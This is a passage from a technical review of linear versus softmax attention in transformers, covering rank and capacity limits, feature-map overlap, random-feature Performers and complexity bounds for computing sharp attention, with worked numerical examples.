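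With eight keys on the circle, flat weights are at distance 7 from the ideal weights, and no pair of features can get closer than 6. Softmax with one query of length 10 for each key gets within 0.11.

The paper defines the capacity of a similarity function as the largest N for which attention can come arbitrarily close to the identity matrix. Linear attention has a capacity of at most C, while softmax has infinite capacity once queries and keys have at least two dimensions. For any number of keys on a circle, a long enough query can give nearly all its weight to its own key. The required length grows quickly with the number of keys. A weight of 0.9 needs a query of length about 10 for eight keys and about 940 for eighty. A trained model has a limited range of scores, so it cannot reach the infinite capacity that the formula allows. In 64 dimensions, keys can be spread much farther apart,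 and the scores need not be nearly so large.

The rank limit needs to be stated more carefully for text models because they use a causal mask. *RankFormer* (2026), which studies time series, proves that a causal softmax attention matrix always has full rank. The mask makes the matrix triangular, every token's weight on itself is positive, and a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank. The masked matrix of linear attention with elu(x) + 1 also has full rank, because every similarity is positive, so the rank of the whole masked matrix does not distinguish linear attention of this kind from softmax attention.

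The difference in rank reappears in blocks away from the diagonal, such as the queries of the second half of a text against the keys of the first half. The mask removes no entries there, and linear attention has to carry all the information from the first half through its state at the midpoint. In the block-by-block comparison in *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025), softmax attention can reach rank 256 for blocks of 256 tokens and keys with 64 entries, while linear attention cannot exceed 64.

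The rank of an attention matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, which doesn't determine how sharp those rows are. If every query puts its full weight on the first token, the matrix has rank one and is perfectly sharp. High rank doesn't guarantee sharpness either. *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* gives an example of a similarity function whose attention matrices have unbounded rank but whose capacity is two.

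One way to raise the limit is to keep several states. *MHLA* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the tokens into blocks and computes a separate S and Z for each. Each block's queries then use that block's own weighted mixture of all the states. The bound on the rank becomes the sum, over all blocks, of the smaller of C and the block length. With 16 blocks of 64 tokens and 64 features, the bound rises from 64 to 1,024, which is full rank.

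The model learns the mixing coefficients in training, and they depend on a query's position, not its content. Two queries in the same block read the same mixture, so the limit of C still applies within the block. This works better for images, where nearby positions matter most, than for finding a name that could be anywhere in a text.

### Overlapping features

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes the state as an associative memory that stores each value under its key. A query retrieves one value cleanly only if every other key gets zero weight, which requires the inner product of φ(q) with each of those keys' features to be zero. Keys are completely separate only if they have perpendicular features. A space with C dimensions has at most C mutually perpendicular directions, so a head with C features can keep at most C keys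 completely separate. Any further key adds some of its value to the results for others.

If features are never negative, an inner product is zero exactly when no feature is positive in both vectors. With elu(x) + 1 every feature is positive, so no off-target weight is ever exactly zero. ReLU can produce true zeros. On the circle, it gives the first key a weight of 0.41, its two neighbours 0.29 each and the other five keys zero. But the keys at 180, 225 and 270 degrees have no positive entries, so ReLU turns them into zero vectors and no query can give them any weight.

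The patterns of shares set an exact limit on this trade. Each feature's shares add up to one across all the keys, so the shares in C features add up to C. A key's weight never exceeds its largest share in any feature. If we take the highest weight that each of N keys can reach for any query, these weights therefore add up to at most C, and their average is at most C/N. That limit is 0.25 for eight keys and two features, and 0.064 for 1,000 keys and 64 features. It holds for any non-negative feature map and any choice of queries and keys.

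A sharper feature map can only move weight from some keys to others. For example, raising the ReLU features of the keys to the third power increases the first key's highest possible weight from 0.41 to 0.59 but lowers that of the key at 45 degrees from 0.29 to 0.21.

More features help. Schlag and colleagues designed a map that turns two entries into four features, one for each quadrant of the plane, of which at most one is positive for any input. Rotating the circle of eight keys by 22.5 degrees puts two keys in each quadrant and none on an axis. A query pointing at any key then gives that key and the other key in its quadrant a weight of 0.5 each, and the remaining six zero. This reaches the limit of C/N. For longer vectors, their map builds features from products of pairs of entries, and a setting ν gives 2dν features for d entries. The additional features increase both the capacity and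 the size of the state.

Perfect separation may be too much to ask. *Kernelized Linear Attention* asks how many keys fit if some overlap is acceptable, where overlap is the inner product of two feature vectors scaled to length 1. A classical result, the Welch bound, limits how small the overlap can be. Among T such vectors with C entries, where T is larger than C, at least one pair overlaps by

√[(T − C) / (C(T − 1))]

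or more. For 100,000 keys, the bound allows an overlap of 0.05 only with 399 features or more, and an overlap of 0.20 with as few as 25. Random vectors need far more, about 18,400 and 1,150. *Kernelized Linear Attention* also proves that squared features, whose similarity is (q·k)², can hold a number of keys that grows exponentially with the length of the key if the tolerated overlap is fixed.

However, small overlaps still add up. If 100,000 keys each overlap with the query by 0.05 and the matching key overlaps by 1, the others add up to 5,000 and the matching key gets a weight of 0.0002. With softmax, if the scores are 20 times the overlaps, the match scores 20 and the others 1, and the exponential widens this gap enough to give the matching key a weight above 0.999. Linear attention can concentrate the weight like this only if the other overlaps are small compared with 1/N, where N is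 the number of keys.

If features can be negative, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, which reduces interference. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that the ratio of noise to signal is then about N, the number of stored pairs, divided by the length of the keys. To recall pairs reliably, a head should therefore still store at most about as many as its keys have entries. Experiments are needed to find how many pairs trained models can recall.

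### Softmax as a sum of recurrences

The Taylor series of the exponential shows what linear attention leaves out. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, use it to rewrite softmax attention as a sum of recurrent networks:

y = G·[H₀ + q·H₁ + (q⊗q)·H₂/2 + (q⊗q⊗q)·H₃/6 + …]

G is one divided by the normaliser, and q⊗q is the list of all products of two entries of q. H₀ is the plain sum of the values so far. H₁ is the sum of the tables kvᵀ, H₂ uses the products of two key entries in place of k, and so on. Each Hₙ is a running sum that a model could update token by token, like the state S. Linear attention with no feature map has only the H₁ term, which depends on each key entry separately, while the higher terms depend on products of key entries.

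Hₙ has dⁿ rows, so in a head with keys of 64 entries, H₁₀ has about 10¹⁸ rows, too many for any machine to store. The decomposition helps explain softmax but saves no computation or memory. Testing it requires computing the score of every pair and raising it to each power.

Mongaras and Larson trained language models with the Llama 2 design, about 300 million parameters and texts of 1,024 tokens, changing only the attention. As they added powers of the score, the training loss moved smoothly from the level of linear attention to that of softmax. With all terms up to the tenth, the difference from softmax was negligible. They also added powers of the similarity to three kinds of linear attention, which used elu(x) + 1, ReLU and cosine similarity. The first two improved but never fully matched softmax, even with ten terms, and cosine similarity did not improve.

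With ten terms, the similarity is close to the exponential of φ(q)·φ(k), but the model still does worse than with softmax attention. Mongaras and Larson suspect the feature map φ, because it confines queries and keys to part of their space. ReLU, for instance, sets every negative entry to zero before the comparison. They don't test this idea. If they are right, linear attention does worse both because φ discards information and because the similarity leaves out the higher-order terms.

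Ten terms are not enough for every score. The table applies the truncated series to the circle, with the query of length 10.

| Highest power kept | Weight on the first key | Weight on the opposite key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | −1.13 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.90 | <0.01 |
| All (softmax) | 0.90 | <0.01 |

Even powers are positive for a score of −10 as well as 10, so the opposite key gets too much weight until there are enough terms for the odd powers to cancel them. Larger scores need more terms. A model trained with ten terms can learn to keep its scores in the range where ten are enough, which may explain the close match in the experiment.

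The experiments also test the exponential and the division separately. When Mongaras and Larson divided by the length of the output vector instead of the sum of similarities, the loss tracked that of ordinary softmax almost exactly on three datasets. The match held in a model of about 2 billion parameters and on texts of 4,096 tokens, though time limits cut some of these runs short. Replacing the exponential with ReLU features while keeping the new division made the loss much worse. For training loss, at least, the exponential matters more than the exact form of the division.

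### What one head can still do

Despite these limits, linear attention can still put sharp weights on a few keys. Suppose the keys are (6, −6) and (−6, 6) and the query is (6, −6). With elu(x) + 1, the keys' features are about (7, 0.002) and (0.002, 7), and the matching key gets a weight of 0.999. A head with 64 features can do the same for up to 64 keys, or for 64 groups of keys if it does not need to distinguish keys within a group. That may be enough for a head that looks for the most recent verb or for one of a few types of token. The limits apply when many different queries have to find many different items in the same text.

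Even when the weights are flat, the output can carry information about which key got the most weight. In the circle example, the first key's value has the largest share of the output, 0.22 against 0.19 for the next largest. If the eight values are distinct enough, a later nonlinear step in the network could pick out the one with the largest weight.

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) calculates how many pairs a memory can hold if the right item only has to rank first among all the candidates. It finds that a memory of d × d numbers can hold n pairs as long as d²/(n log n) stays above 2. For d = 64 and the natural logarithm, that is roughly 350 pairs, compared with 64 for perfect separation. The threshold is exact only in the limit of large d. It also applies to the best possible matrix, chosen after seeing all the pairs, and the running sum S of linear attention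 need not be that matrix.

Real models also have many heads and layers. Eight heads with 64 features each hold 512 patterns between them, and a different set of keys can stand out in each head. A second layer can work on the output of the first, and the feed-forward networks between layers can sharpen a blurred result before the next lookup. The limits on one layer therefore do not carry over directly to a whole model, but depth does not fully remove them. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) treats linear attention as a communication protocol, in which a fixed-size state must carry everything a later token needs, and proves lower bounds for it on certain tasks.

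## Theorems on tasks where one item matters

Flat weights hurt performance only if the task needs sharp ones. Three theoretical studies, all co-authored by the mathematician Claire Boyer, define tasks simple enough that one can calculate the lowest error each kind of attention can reach. Softmax attention reaches a lower error in two of the studies, and linear attention does at least as well in the third.

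In all three studies, linear attention means a simpler operator than the one Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed. Its weight is the inner product of query and key, with no feature map and no division by the sum of the similarities. We can call it plain linear attention.

### Finding one relevant token

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, analyse single-location regression, a task that *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) introduced. The input is a sequence of L tokens, each a long vector of normally distributed random numbers. Two hidden directions, the same for every sequence, define the task. A token's inner product with the first direction is its score, which helps to identify the relevant token. Its inner product with the second direction is its content. The correct answer is the content of the one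 relevant token.

In the "max" version, the relevant token is the one with the highest score. In the "spiked" version, the relevant token is at a random position and has √ν added to its score, where ν is the signal strength.

The model is a single attention head that has to learn both hidden directions. It turns the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the contents. Softmax attention computes the weights with a softmax over the scores, while plain linear attention uses 1 + score. The head can also scale the scores and the contents. The 1 is added because without it, the gradients that should lead the head to the hidden directions vanish at the start of training.

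Suppose four tokens have scores 0.3, −1.2, 1.8 and 0.5 and contents −0.4, 1.1, 0.9 and −1.5. The answer in the max version is 0.9, the content of the third token. The best plain linear weights for sequences of four tokens are 0.33, −0.06, 0.71 and 0.38, which give −0.12. The third token gets the largest weight, but the fourth adds −0.57 to the sum and nearly cancels the third's contribution. A softmax head that multiplies the scores by 10 gives the third token more than 99.999 percent of the weight and outputs 0.9.

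The error can be worked out in a few steps. The contents are independent of the scores and of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a predictor that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 1. If the head gives each token the weight a·(1 + b·score), its average squared error is

1 − 2a(1 + b·f) + a²L(1 + b²)

where f is the average of the highest of L scores. The middle term rewards weight on the relevant token. The last term is the average sum of all the squared weights, and it penalises weight on any token. The error is smallest at a = 1/L and b = f, where it equals

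1 − (1 + f²)/L

At this optimum, the average weight on the relevant token is (1 + f²)/L, so the error is one minus that weight.

| Tokens L | Average highest score f | Average weight on the relevant token | Error, plain linear | Error, equal weights | Error, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0 |
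| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

The highest of L random scores grows only as about the square root of 2 ln L, and a straight-line weight grows in proportion to it, while the number of irrelevant tokens grows as L. A larger a would put more weight on the relevant token but would also increase the interference from all the others, which grows with the square of a. As L grows, the error of plain linear attention therefore approaches 1, the error of always answering zero. Softmax attention avoids this trade-off because it can multiply the scores by an ever larger factor until the highest one gets all the weight.

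The spiked version is less one-sided, because both errors go to zero as the signal strength ν grows. Softmax attention's error shrinks exponentially in ν, while plain linear attention's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ν. With ten tokens, Duranthon and colleagues' formula gives plain linear attention an error of 0.09 at ν = 100 and 0.01 at ν = 1,000. If the sequence gets longer while ν stays fixed, every method eventually fails, because some irrelevant tokens will by chance score higher than the raised one.

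Part of plain linear attention's disadvantage is that it doesn't divide the weights by their sum, as softmax does. Suppose the scores carry no information and sequences of one, two and three tokens are equally common. The best head then gives each token in a sequence of length L a weight of 1/L. Softmax attention does this automatically and reaches the lowest possible error, 0.39. Plain linear attention has to use the same weight at every length, and its best choice, 1/2, gives an error of 0.50.

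### What the result depends on

The best prediction here is an average of the contents, each weighted by the probability that its token is the relevant one. Softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error because its weights can equal these probabilities. In both versions, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of a multiple of the difference between their scores, and softmax weights have the same form. For the spiked version, this follows naturally from normally distributed scores. A task in which the probabilities depended on the scores in another way would favour another function.

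The task also has no learned query. The query is in effect the same for every sequence, so a head never has to answer many queries from one state, which is where the limits on rank and on the number of features apply. Duranthon and colleagues note that without a query, softmax attention becomes a special case of attention with a feature map. Their theorem therefore compares linear and exponential weights and does not cover the effect of a fixed-size state.

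The minimum error they derive for plain linear attention is the minimum among heads that use one hidden direction for scores and the other for contents. In their simulations, training from a random start stays near such heads. They found other local minima, where the head mixes up the two directions, but the error there was higher.

For a limited number of training examples, they calculated the error with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Softmax attention still had the lower error in every setting they tested, all with sequences of three tokens, and simulated training closely matched the calculation.

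Softmax is not optimal for every extension of the task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a version with several hidden directions and several heads. A softmax head cannot respond well both to a direction and to its opposite, and because its weights must add up to one, it returns noise when no token matches. A variant called softmax-1, which lets a head return almost nothing, can express the best predictor. The requirement that weights add up to one also makes trained models put unused weight on sink tokens.

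### Choosing between two clusters

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026) study denoising in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*. A clean point belongs to one of two clusters, whose centres m₁ and m₂ are equally far from the origin, and varies around its centre with variance γ². Noise of variance ξ² then shifts it to the observed position z. The head has to estimate the clean point from z, given a prompt of infinitely many other noisy points from the same clusters.

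The best estimate is

[γ²·z + ξ²·(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂)] / (γ² + ξ²)

where β₁ and β₂ are the probabilities, given z, that the point came from each cluster. This estimate pulls the observation towards a cluster centre, and which centre depends on the observation.

A softmax head with an infinite prompt produces an output of the same form. If U is the product of its key and query matrices and V its value matrix, the output is

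V·[(γ² + ξ²)·U·z + α₁m₁ + α₂m₂]

The weights α₁ and α₂ come from a softmax over the clusters and change with z. With a suitable U, they equal β₁ and β₂. But a single matrix V scales both the observation and the centres, while the best estimate scales the observation by γ²/(γ² + ξ²) and the centres by ξ²/(γ² + ξ²). Gabet and colleagues prove that one head can apply both factors only if γ² = ξ², and that two heads are always enough.

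A lemma shows that, in an infinite prompt, a stack of plain linear attention layers can only multiply z by a fixed matrix, however many layers and heads it has. One layer sums (q·k)·v over the prompt and divides by the number of tokens. In an infinite prompt this becomes V·M·U·z, where M is the average of t·tᵀ over all prompt tokens t. M depends on the clusters but not on z, so the layer multiplies every token by the same matrix. Several heads add their matrices together, which gives another fixed matrix. The next layer receives the original tokens multiplied by that matrix, so it also multiplies them by a fixed matrix. The best estimate is not linear in z, so the lowest error of any such stack is strictly above the best possible error.

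The theorem guarantees a gap but does not give its size. For example, if the centres are at 3 and −3 on a line and equally common, with γ² = 1 and ξ² = 4, the best matrix multiplies the observation along this line by 10/14.

| Observation | Probability of the cluster at 3 | Best estimate | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 2.87 | 2.14 |
| 6 | >0.99 | 3.60 | 4.29 |

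The linear estimate undershoots near the middle and overshoots far out. Its average squared error along the line is 2.86, a moderate loss in this case compared with 2.31 for the best estimate. Leaving the observation as it is gives an error of 4.

The matrices of the two heads in this theorem depend on the positions of the clusters. Gabet and colleagues also give a layer whose matrices depend only on γ² and ξ² and that is optimal for any two centres at equal distance from the origin, in any proportions. This layer adds each head's input to its output, as transformers usually do, and gets its information about the centres from the weighted average over the prompt. Gabet and colleagues do not prove that training finds the two-head solution, but in a two-dimensional experiment gradient descent brought the error close to the optimum.

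These stacks contain no feed-forward networks, which are nonlinear, so the lemma does not carry over to a complete model with plain linear attention.

### Where softmax attention is itself linear

Gabet and colleagues' result needs the two clusters. They point out that if the prompt comes from a single Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance Γ, then with an infinite prompt the softmax head becomes V·(m + Γ·U·z), a matrix times the query plus a constant.

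In one dimension, Gaussian tokens x with mean 0 and variance 1 have a density proportional to exp(−x²/2). A softmax head weights each token by exp(u·x), where u is proportional to the query, and returns the weighted average. The weighted density is proportional to exp(−(x − u)²/2), which is the same bell curve centred at u. The average over an infinite context is therefore exactly u, so doubling the query doubles the output. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses the same shift to show that softmax and normalised linear heads give the same predictions when the context is infinite.

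Even with two clusters, the selective part of softmax attention can be unnecessary. When the task is to classify points from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the best score is a linear function of the point. Gabet and colleagues show that a softmax head's output in this task is a linear function plus one S-shaped term, and that the head can represent the best score by making that term zero or constant.

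*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) examines how this limit affects finite prompts and training. Its normalised linear attention divides the sum of (q·k)·v by the number of tokens L, not by the normaliser of Katharopoulos and colleagues, which would be close to zero for tokens with mean zero. For such tokens, normalised linear attention and softmax attention converge to the same output as L grows, but they generally do not if the mean m is nonzero, because the linear version then has an additional term in m·mᵀ.

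Their test case is in-context linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden vector w and contains L pairs of an input x and a number y = w·x. The model must predict w·x for a new input. Plain linear attention suits this task very well. With the new input as query, each x as key and each y as value, it computes

(1/L)·[(x_new·x₁)·y₁ + … + (x_new·x_L)·y_L]

When the inputs have independent entries of variance 1, the average of y·x approaches w as the number of pairs grows, so this sum approaches the correct answer, x_new·w. Each pair gives a little evidence about w, and no single pair contains the answer.

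Boursier and Boyer prove that softmax attention, trained from a suitable small starting point, comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error if the prompts are long enough. In their experiments, with five-dimensional inputs, noisy y and 500,000 training steps, linear attention had the lower error at every prompt length they compared, and the gap narrowed as the prompts grew. A softmax head can approximate the linear one by making its scores small, since exp(s) is then close to 1 + s. The 1 adds the average of the values to the output, and this average is not quite zero in a short prompt. This may explain part of the gap.

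Softmax attention trained more stably than linear attention. Some runs of the linear model failed to train, and Boursier and Boyer repeated them with other random seeds, so their comparison of final errors covers only linear models that trained successfully.

### Selecting and averaging

The results seem to conflict, because the max version of single-location regression also has Gaussian tokens, yet softmax attention solves it perfectly and plain linear attention is nearly useless.

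The difference is that Boursier and Boyer fix the size of the scores and lengthen the prompt, whereas the max task fixes the length and lets the softmax head make the scores as large as it needs. In the one-dimensional example, the linear answer for a query with u = 5 is 5. Only about one token in 3.5 million is larger than 5, and the largest of 1,000 tokens is 3.2 on average. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest item, so with 1,000 tokens the head's output falls well short of 5, and most of its weight goes to a few of the largest tokens. With u = 1, about one token in six exceeds the target, and 1,000 tokens are enough to bring the output close to its limit.

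In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) bound the distance between a softmax layer's output on n tokens and its infinite-prompt limit. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, but its constant grows exponentially with the size of the queries. For Gaussian tokens and hard attention, the rate falls to 1/√(ln n). At that rate, going from a thousand tokens to a million would reduce the distance by a factor of 1.4, compared with 32 at the 1/√n rate. The paper also reports measured rates slower than 1/√n on real text with two trained language models, BigBird and BERT. A sharp head can therefore remain far from its linear limit at any practical length.

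How sharply a head should concentrate its attention depends on the task. In regression, every pair is equally useful, the right weights are proportional to plain inner products, and softmax's exponential only adds error. In single-location regression, only one token contains the answer. The denoising task is an intermediate case because thousands of tokens may be relevant, but the query determines which ones.

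Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) study another intermediate case in *Softmax ≥ Linear*. Each prompt contains labelled points on a sphere, and a point's label is that of the nearest of several hidden class vectors, which change from prompt to prompt. The labels of points close to the query are the most informative. The paper shows that plain linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on a linear classifier. Softmax attention can do the same with a similarity that fades with distance, and its normaliser makes the step smaller when many points lie near the query. Softmax attention did better in the harder settings, and ablations indicate that this advantage required both the shape of the similarity and the adaptive step.

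### Which results cover elu(x) + 1

For linear attention, the theorems of Duranthon, Gabet, Boursier and their colleagues cover only the plain inner product, not the version with elu(x) + 1 and its normaliser.

For single-location regression, the closest evidence is numerical. Duranthon and colleagues tested attention weights computed by applying softplus, log(1 + eˣ), to the scores and dividing by the sum. Like elu(x) + 1, softplus behaves like eˣ for very negative x and like a straight line for large x. The error of softplus attention lay between those of plain linear and softmax attention. Varying sequence lengths did not hurt it, because its weights are normalised, but its gap to softmax widened for longer sequences. Duranthon and colleagues explain that softplus grows too slowly for the relevant token to dominate the others.

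That gap partly reflects the head's setup. If the key map can subtract a large constant from the score, every key entry becomes negative, where elu(x) + 1 is exactly eˣ. Each feature is then the exponential of the score times a fixed factor, and the normaliser cancels that factor, leaving softmax weights. The same shift would bring softplus very close to softmax, but the softplus head in the study had no such shift. A single linear attention head can solve single-location regression almost perfectly because the task has only one query.

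The lemma about stacks also fails for elu(x) + 1. Gabet and colleagues show that any positive similarity, once divided by its sum, weighs the clusters differently for different queries. Suppose a head uses the two entries x and −x as both query and key for a position x on the line. If there are equal numbers of tokens at 3 and −3, a query at either position gives about 98 percent of its weight to the tokens at that position, so the head selects clusters quite well. The theorem leaves open whether a stack of such heads can reach the best denoising error.

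The equivalence on Gaussian prompts does not transfer either. With elu(x) + 1, the output for an infinite prompt is a ratio of two weighted sums of the query's features, which is generally not linear in the query.

Opazo (2026), in *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention*, proves a theorem that does apply to elu(x) + 1. A rank argument shows that when one head with any normalised non-negative similarity has to find the smallest overlap among three tokens, the number of features it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits per token. The proof assumes that the answer must be correct on every possible input and that only a linear function plus a constant follows the head.

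## Approximating the exponential, and what exact sharp attention costs

No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly, but a random one can match it on average. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, used such a map in the Performer, a transformer that estimates softmax attention with the running sums of linear attention. The estimate is good when the attention weights are flat but poor when they are sharp. Results from complexity theory suggest that every other fast method has a similar limit.

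### Features that average to the exponential

Let x and y be the query and the key, each divided by the fourth root of d, so that x·y is the usual score q·k/√d. The Performer draws m random vectors ω₁ to ωₘ whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It uses the same vectors for every query and key, and its features are

φⱼ(x) = exp(ωⱼ·x − ‖x‖²/2) / √m

Multiplying a feature of the query x by the same feature of the key y gives exp(ω·(x + y) − ‖x‖²/2 − ‖y‖²/2) / m. For a standard normal ω, the average of exp(ω·z) is exp(‖z‖²/2). Here z = x + y, and ‖x + y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + 2x·y, so the squared lengths cancel and the product averages to exp(x·y) / m. The sum over all m features therefore averages to the softmax similarity, exp(x·y). The rest works as in ordinary linear attention, with a state of m rows.

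An older method uses sines and cosines to get the same average. Unlike exponential features, which are always positive, sines and cosines can be negative, so the estimated normaliser can be near zero or negative. Choromanski and colleagues found that training became unstable or failed as a result.

The error formulas show that exponential features are most accurate when the similarity is low, and sines and cosines when it is high. Suppose x and y both have squared length s. If they point in opposite directions, x + y is zero, and a single exponential feature gives the correct similarity, exp(−s), whatever ω is. If they are identical, the sines and cosines are exact and the exponential features are at their worst. Most keys in a long text have little to do with the query, so precision at low scores keeps the model stable, but a sharp head depends on the few high scores, where exponential features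 are least accurate.

### Why sharp patterns are hardest to approximate

With m independent features, the mean squared error of the estimated similarity, divided by the square of the true value, is

[exp(‖x + y‖²) − 1] / m

When a query and key are identical and their score is s, ‖x + y‖² is 4s. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error that results.

| Score of the match | Weight relative to a key with score 0 | Error with 256 features | Features for a 10 percent error |
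|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 16% | 639 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 46% | 5,360 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 341% | 298,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 2,520% | 16 million |
| 5 | 148 | 138,000% | 49 billion |

At high scores, nearly every draw of the random vectors gives an estimate far below the true value, and a few overshoot enormously. The error in the final weights is smaller than the table shows, because all keys share the same random vectors and dividing by the normaliser cancels part of the error.

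Performers also have a limit that no cancellation removes. If the keys all have the same length, each random feature spreads its shares over them exactly as softmax would for the query ωⱼ. A Performer's weights are then a weighted average of the softmax patterns of m random queries, so a key can get a large weight only if at least one of those queries gives it a large weight. The limit on non-negative feature maps also applies, so with 256 features and 1,000 keys, the highest weight each key can reach is at most 0.256 on average across the keys.

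Choromanski and colleagues reduce the error by making the random vectors perpendicular to one another. The guaranteed reduction in relative squared error is at most 2/(d + 2), or 0.03 for a head of dimension 64. That error is about 47 at a score of 2 with 64 features, so the guaranteed reduction hardly matters, though the measured reduction may be larger.

They also prove that a certain number of features (here sines and cosines) is enough to approximate every similarity to within a fixed error. This number does not depend on the length of the text, but it grows with the largest possible score s, through a factor of exp(2s). Singling out one token among n takes a score gap of about ln n, and if s has to grow at that rate, the factor becomes n² and the saving is lost. The theorem gives only a sufficient number of features, so fewer might be enough.

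Later work attacks the variance directly. Much of it comes from rare, very long random vectors. A successor called FAVOR++ multiplies each feature by exp(A‖ω‖²), where A is a negative number, and adjusts the other constants to keep the average correct. The relative squared error becomes

[exp(‖x + y‖² / (1 − 8A) + d·ln((1 − 4A) / √(1 − 8A))) − 1] / m

As A becomes more negative, the first term in the exponent shrinks and the second grows. For a match with score 10 in a head of dimension 64, the best A lowers the exponent from 40 to about 22. Getting the typical error down to 100 percent then takes about 5 billion features instead of 240 million billion.

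*FAVOR#* (Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single number A and the other constants with matrices. On vectors taken from small images, this cut the variance by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000, compared with FAVOR++. FAVOR# also did better than other random-feature methods on speech and language tasks. But it chooses its matrices to minimise the logarithm of the variance (shifted by the squared similarity), averaged over all pairs of queries and keys. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the one pair that a copying head needs is only one of about 17 million in that average.

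### How well the approximation works in trained models

Choromanski and colleagues loaded the weights of a trained softmax model into a Performer. Its accuracy started at 0.07, because small errors in one layer grow in the layers after it, but brief further training restored it. On PG-19, a collection of books, a Performer with fixed random vectors stopped improving too early. It matched the softmax model only with vectors redrawn from time to time.

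On protein sequences, 36-layer models with approximated softmax were as accurate as those with exact softmax. The most accurate model used random features with ReLU in place of the exponential, so predicting the next element of a protein evidently did not need the exponential.

The effect of the number of features is clearer in translation. Schlag and colleagues compared feature maps on English-to-German translation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Exact softmax attention scored 27.7 and elu(x) + 1 scored 26.8. The Performer scored 24.4 with 64 features, 25.3 with 256 and 27.7 with 512.

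The Performer can match softmax, but with few features, its noisy estimate of the exponential did worse than a simpler function calculated exactly. Using 512 features saves arithmetic only on texts longer than 512 tokens, and few sentences come close to that length.

### The threshold at √(log n)

Complexity theorists ask whether any algorithm, with or without random features, could get within a small error of the softmax output on every input in much less than n² steps. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the nearly complete answer that Alman and Song gave in 2023 for heads whose dimension is proportional to log n. An algorithm can finish in nearly linear time if the entries of the queries and keys stay well below √(log n), but if the entries can reach that size, every algorithm needs nearly quadratic time,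 assuming a certain hardness conjecture holds.

The threshold is roughly the entry size at which softmax can first single out a token, so the fast algorithm covers only weights that are nearly flat. If the score is the inner product divided by d, entries of magnitude at most B give scores between −B² and B², a gap of at most 2B². With a million tokens and entries no larger than 1, the gap is at most 2, and no weight can exceed 7.4 millionths. Giving one token half of the weight takes a gap of 13.8, which requires entries of about 2.6.

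The fast algorithm is a form of linear attention because it replaces the exponential with a polynomial in q·k, which has a finite feature map. But a polynomial of degree p approximates eˢ well only for scores up to about p. For a head of dimension 20, degree 2 takes 231 features, degree 5 takes 53,130, and degree 20 takes 138 billion, which is far more than the length of a sequence of 2²⁰ (about a million) tokens.

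### Small heads at any temperature

For a fixed head dimension d, sharp attention can take less than quadratic time. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that a sharp head gives most keys almost no weight. For each query, their algorithm drops every key whose score is more than about ln(n/ε) below the best one, since together these keys change the output by less than the permitted error ε. The remaining scores lie in a narrow band, so once the best score is subtracted from each, a low-degree polynomial approximates the exponential accurately enough. A geometric data structure then adds up the polynomial's terms over the remaining keys. The running time grows as n^(2 − 1/d) and barely depends on the temperature.

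In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (November 2026), Huang and Chen lowered the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. The table compares the two for a million tokens, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Head dimension | Exponent, 2025 | Saving over n² | Exponent, 2026 | Saving over n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
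| 4 | 1.75 | 32 | 1.33 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 5.6 | 1.60 | 251 |
| 64 | 1.98 | 1.2 | 1.94 | 2.3 |

At the head dimensions that language models use, the saving is so small that the omitted factors would almost certainly cancel it. The algorithms could help when a large head's query or key matrix has very low rank, because the saving then depends on the rank instead of the dimension.

Huang and Chen also explain why further progress would be difficult. When all entries are whole numbers, softmax attention can find the largest inner product between each of n queries and any of n keys. After multiplying the queries by β and running attention with the keys as values, one takes the inner product of each output with its original query. The result is a weighted average of that query's scores and lies within (ln n)/β of the largest. With 1,000 keys and β = 14, the gap is less than 0.5, so rounding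 up gives the exact maximum. Any faster algorithm for sharp attention in a fixed dimension would therefore speed up this search, a problem that geometers have studied for decades.

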